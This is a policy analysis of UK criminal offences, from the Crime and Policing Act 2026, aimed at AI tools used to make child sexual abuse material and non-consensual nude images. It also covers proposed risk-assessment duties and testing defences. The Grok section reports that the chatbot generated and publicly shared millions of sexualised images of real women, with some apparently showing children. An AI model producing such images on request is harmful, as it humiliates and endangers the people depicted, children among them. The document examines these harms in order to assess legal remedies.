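Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating CSAM or facilitating its creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a file on a laptop and a website that runs a model for its customers. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is also guilty.

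People have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what the model or tool was and had no cause to suspect it. People who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time also have a defence. There are further defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. A website that stores users' files is not liable for a model it didn't know about, provided it removes the model promptly on finding out. This gives the IWF some leverage, because a host that ignores a warning loses its protection.

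The test is whether someone "made or adapted" a model or tool for CSAM, so being capable of producing it isn't enough. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who had proposed an earlier version, complained in March 2026 that ministers had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for this purpose, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The final text is a little wider because it omits the word "exclusively", so a model tuned for both adult pornography and CSAM should still be covered.

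### From illegal images to illegal tools

Asato did not discuss the image-generator offence in her two speeches on the Bill, on 18 June 2025 and 14 April 2026. She has called for nudification tools to be banned for everyone, so she would probably consider the offence too narrow because it leaves out apps sold for pictures of adults.

Ministers came to accept her position over about a year. They first replied that the images were already illegal, but in December 2025 they announced the nudification offence. On 12 January 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that it would stop companies supplying "tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images", according to Westminster Brief.

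Parliament passed a stronger offence than Kendall's wording, which could have let a seller claim that its app was for consenting adults and left prosecutors to disprove it. Section 99 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was doing so. Consent is relevant only to a defence, which requires suppliers to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

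This offence doesn't cover possession, so a pupil doesn't commit it by having an app on a phone. The Act also uses the definition of the images from the 2025 offence of creating fake intimate images of adults. It therefore protects children indirectly, by targeting tools that work on both adults and children.

### One picture, three tools

A 16-year-old boy who makes a nude deepfake of a girl in his class commits an offence whichever tool he uses, but who else is liable depends on the tool.

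If the boy downloaded a model that someone had tuned to produce CSAM, the image-generator offence covers whoever tuned it and whoever supplied it. It also covers the boy for possessing it, unless he can prove one of the defences.

An app marketed for pictures of adults is harder to prosecute under that offence. The supplier would point to its terms and conditions, which probably ban images of children, and prosecutors would have to show that it had made the app for such images anyway. Advertising aimed at school pupils might help them prove this. The nudification offence fits much better, because a reasonable person would have little doubt what the app was for. Having users tick a box to say the person in the photograph has agreed would hardly amount to "all reasonable steps".

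If the boy used a general-purpose model with weak safeguards, the image-generator offence does not cover the developer, because nobody made or adapted the model for CSAM. The nudification offence might, though this is much less certain, because most people would say that a general image editor is for editing images. "All the circumstances" could include a company's decision to keep a feature running after learning that thousands of people were using it to make fake nudes, but only a court can settle how far the phrase extends.

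### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They drew on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center's broader estimate was three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

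Not all of these images were illegal, because "sexualised" includes images that the criminal law doesn't cover. But if just one in ten of the 23,000 met the legal test for CSAM, Grok produced about 2,300 such images in 11 days, roughly half the number of AI-made stills the IWF found in all of 2025.

NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) reports that Grok restricted image creation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and that Musk called efforts to stop such images an "excuse for censorship". The Conservative front bench said that payment details would make abusers easier to identify. Kendall called the change insulting to victims, since anyone willing to pay could carry on. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January.

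An offence limited to purpose-built tools would probably not have applied to any of this, because Grok was built as a general-purpose chatbot. Grok was also far easier to find than a specialist app. Kendall told MPs that 19 million people in the UK were on X.

Users also made sexualised fakes of Asato. In a Commons question on 12 January, listed in Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Asato*, she welcomed the nudification offence. She also asked ministers to work with industry on AI watermarks and on a way for people to mark their pictures as not to be manipulated. Both technical measures are modest. A watermark can prove that a picture is fake, but the girl in it may still be humiliated, and a "do not manipulate" mark works only if the company behind the tool respects it.

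Three weeks later, Asato asked for much more when she and 47 other MPs signed a letter to Kendall on 3 February, published as TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026). They pointed out that the promised ban would apply "only to products with that specific purpose" and not to tools like Grok. They wanted an AI law requiring companies to test their products and assess the risks before launch, because "waiting until after launch is already too late". Asato's earlier campaign had concentrated on apps made to create fake nudes. She had good reason to widen it after Grok, because a criminal trial is far too slow to stop millions of images appearing in 11 days.

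### A duty to check models first

Kidron had already proposed such a duty for CSAM. Her amendment of November 2025, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, would have required providers of online services, including generative AI, to assess the risk of someone using their service to create CSAM. Providers that found a risk would have had to agree with Ofcom on steps to reduce it, or with the National Crime Agency (NCA) if the Online Safety Act did not cover their service. Providers dealing with the NCA would have faced a maximum penalty of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. A revised version, which the Lords debated on 2 March 2026, gave companies 14 days to deal with a risk.

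This design suits general-purpose models better than a purpose test does, because it is based on what a product can do. But the amendment would not have dealt with most of what happened on Grok, because it covered only images of children, which made up less than 1% of the Center's estimate. In their letter, the MPs asked for protection against tools that produce sexualised images of anyone.

The government objected that the duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act, create legal uncertainty and divert the police from catching offenders. Kidron replied that the government had eventually adopted the image-generator offence, after officials used the same arguments about difficulty and capacity to keep it out of two earlier bills. She also said she had offered to back down if anyone could show her that the law already covered the point, but that nobody had been able to.

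The Conservatives raised a better objection, that companies would be assessing their own work without an objective standard. Kidron answered that Parliament normally creates the power and leaves Ofcom and the government to write the guidance. That seems reasonable, though it means the duty's value would have depended on guidance nobody had yet written. She expected to lose the vote, and the Act does not contain her duty.

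Ministers offered two other measures. One brought more AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that chatbots such as Grok must now protect users from illegal content. Kidron welcomed the change but said officials had told her it covered only chatbots, not the generative models she was worried about.

The other measure was the testing defence. Checking a model for CSAM had been legally risky, because a tester whose prompt produced an illegal image had made that image. A document on the Bill published by UK Parliament says that developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told his Conservative counterpart that the government had tabled the defence on 12 November to solve this problem. It lets ministers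 authorise people to test models, and the regulations can set conditions for the testing. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities like the IWF as possible testers.

The defence and Kidron's duty work better together than either does alone. Kidron called the defence "permission, not obligation", and she was right that a careless company can decline to test. But her duty would have been hard to carry out without the defence, because companies can't properly assess a risk they aren't legally allowed to test for.

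The Act's list of offences that the defence can cover includes the image-generator offence but, oddly, not the nudification offence. This may matter little in practice, since testers can possess a nudification tool without committing that offence. Ministers can also add offences to the list by regulations.

### Overbreadth

Some critics think nudification bans are too broad. In *nudification*, a collection of posts on the American site Techdirt, Masnick and Moody discuss a Minnesota law that Musk's side is challenging in court. They accept that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping this abuse, but object that the law applies even when the person in the image consents, and that its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh.

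The British offence handles consent better, because it gives a defence to suppliers who take all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. The defence may offer little protection to the supplier of an app that only makes nudes, because verifying that the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed is hard. Some consensual uses may therefore disappear too, but that is a small loss compared with the risk to children.

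The burden would be more troubling if every general-purpose developer had to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, but the reasonable-person test should prevent this. A developer needs the defence only if prosecutors have first shown that it supplied the tool for use as a generator of intimate images, so the supplier of an ordinary photo editor should never need it.

### Open-weight models

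Open-weight models raise a different problem because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer, so developers can't switch them off or see what people do with them after release. Kidron cited a BBC report that offenders were using a well-known open model to make CSAM, and a finding by Stanford researchers that its training data had contained such material.

The image-generator offence holds whoever adapts the model responsible. This is fair to a developer that took care, but it places no duty on one that didn't. Developers control a model until they release it, and can clean the training data and test the model before then. Kidron's amendment might not have made them do this, because it applied to providers of online services, and a company that only publishes a model for download may not count as one. A duty meant for open-weight models would have to apply to the act of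 releasing them.

### Suppliers abroad

In an interview reported in *Lowestoft MP speaks alongside other women on deepfake images* (Linnecar, 2026), Asato also asked for the law to cover tools used outside the UK when they affect UK residents. Both offences already apply to British nationals, and to companies formed under UK law, when they act abroad. That reach abroad does not extend to foreign companies. Prosecutors could argue that a foreign firm supplies its app in England whenever someone in England uses it, but they would still have to get the people responsible into a British court.

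The same Act's powers to make websites verify the age and consent of people in pornography extend to foreign services with a significant number of UK users, which is closer to what Asato wants. Parliament could extend the nudification offence in a similar way. This would make clear that the law applied to such foreign suppliers, although those in uncooperative countries could still ignore it.

For large companies, Ofcom is the more realistic enforcer. It can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block access to a site. The Conservatives warned that blocking X would punish millions of people for the crimes of some. Kendall answered that blocking is a last resort for companies that refuse to comply with the law.

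Asato doubts that Ofcom is applying enough pressure. In PoliticsHome's *Labour MP Wants Tech-Facilitated Violence Against Women Defined In Law* (2026), she says "nobody's following" its guidance on protecting women and girls, and she wants it to be mandatory. X told her that the fakes of her did not breach its standards, and Ofcom cannot investigate individual cases. A later IBTimes UK report, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, suggests she has reason to worry. It quotes the deepfake expert Henry Ajder, who says Grok and X remain below the standard of other mainstream tools.

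Asato has also brought her own High Court claim against xAI, alleging misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She hopes it will establish that a developer can be liable for how it designs a system, even though someone else typed the request. One supporter of Kidron's amendment told the Lords that a legal duty to assess risk would greatly help parents who bring claims like this for their children. Without that duty, Asato has to rely on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

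### What is in force

The Bill received Royal Assent in April 2026, but most of it needed further regulations to take effect. The nudification offence came into force on 29 June. It applies only to what suppliers did from that date, so it can't cover what happened on Grok in January. It is unclear whether prosecutors had brought a case under it by December 2026.

The power to create testing defences took effect on the same day, but a tester has no protection until ministers make the regulations and authorise that tester. In late August 2026, eighteen months after the government announced the image-generator offence, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still showed it as not in force.

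The European Union's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission, and it also covers AI-generated CSAM. The ban is part of the EU's AI Act, which regulates products and applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based. It therefore reaches foreign suppliers, as Asato wants British law to do. The Act relies mainly on fines, whereas a supplier convicted of the British offence can be imprisoned.
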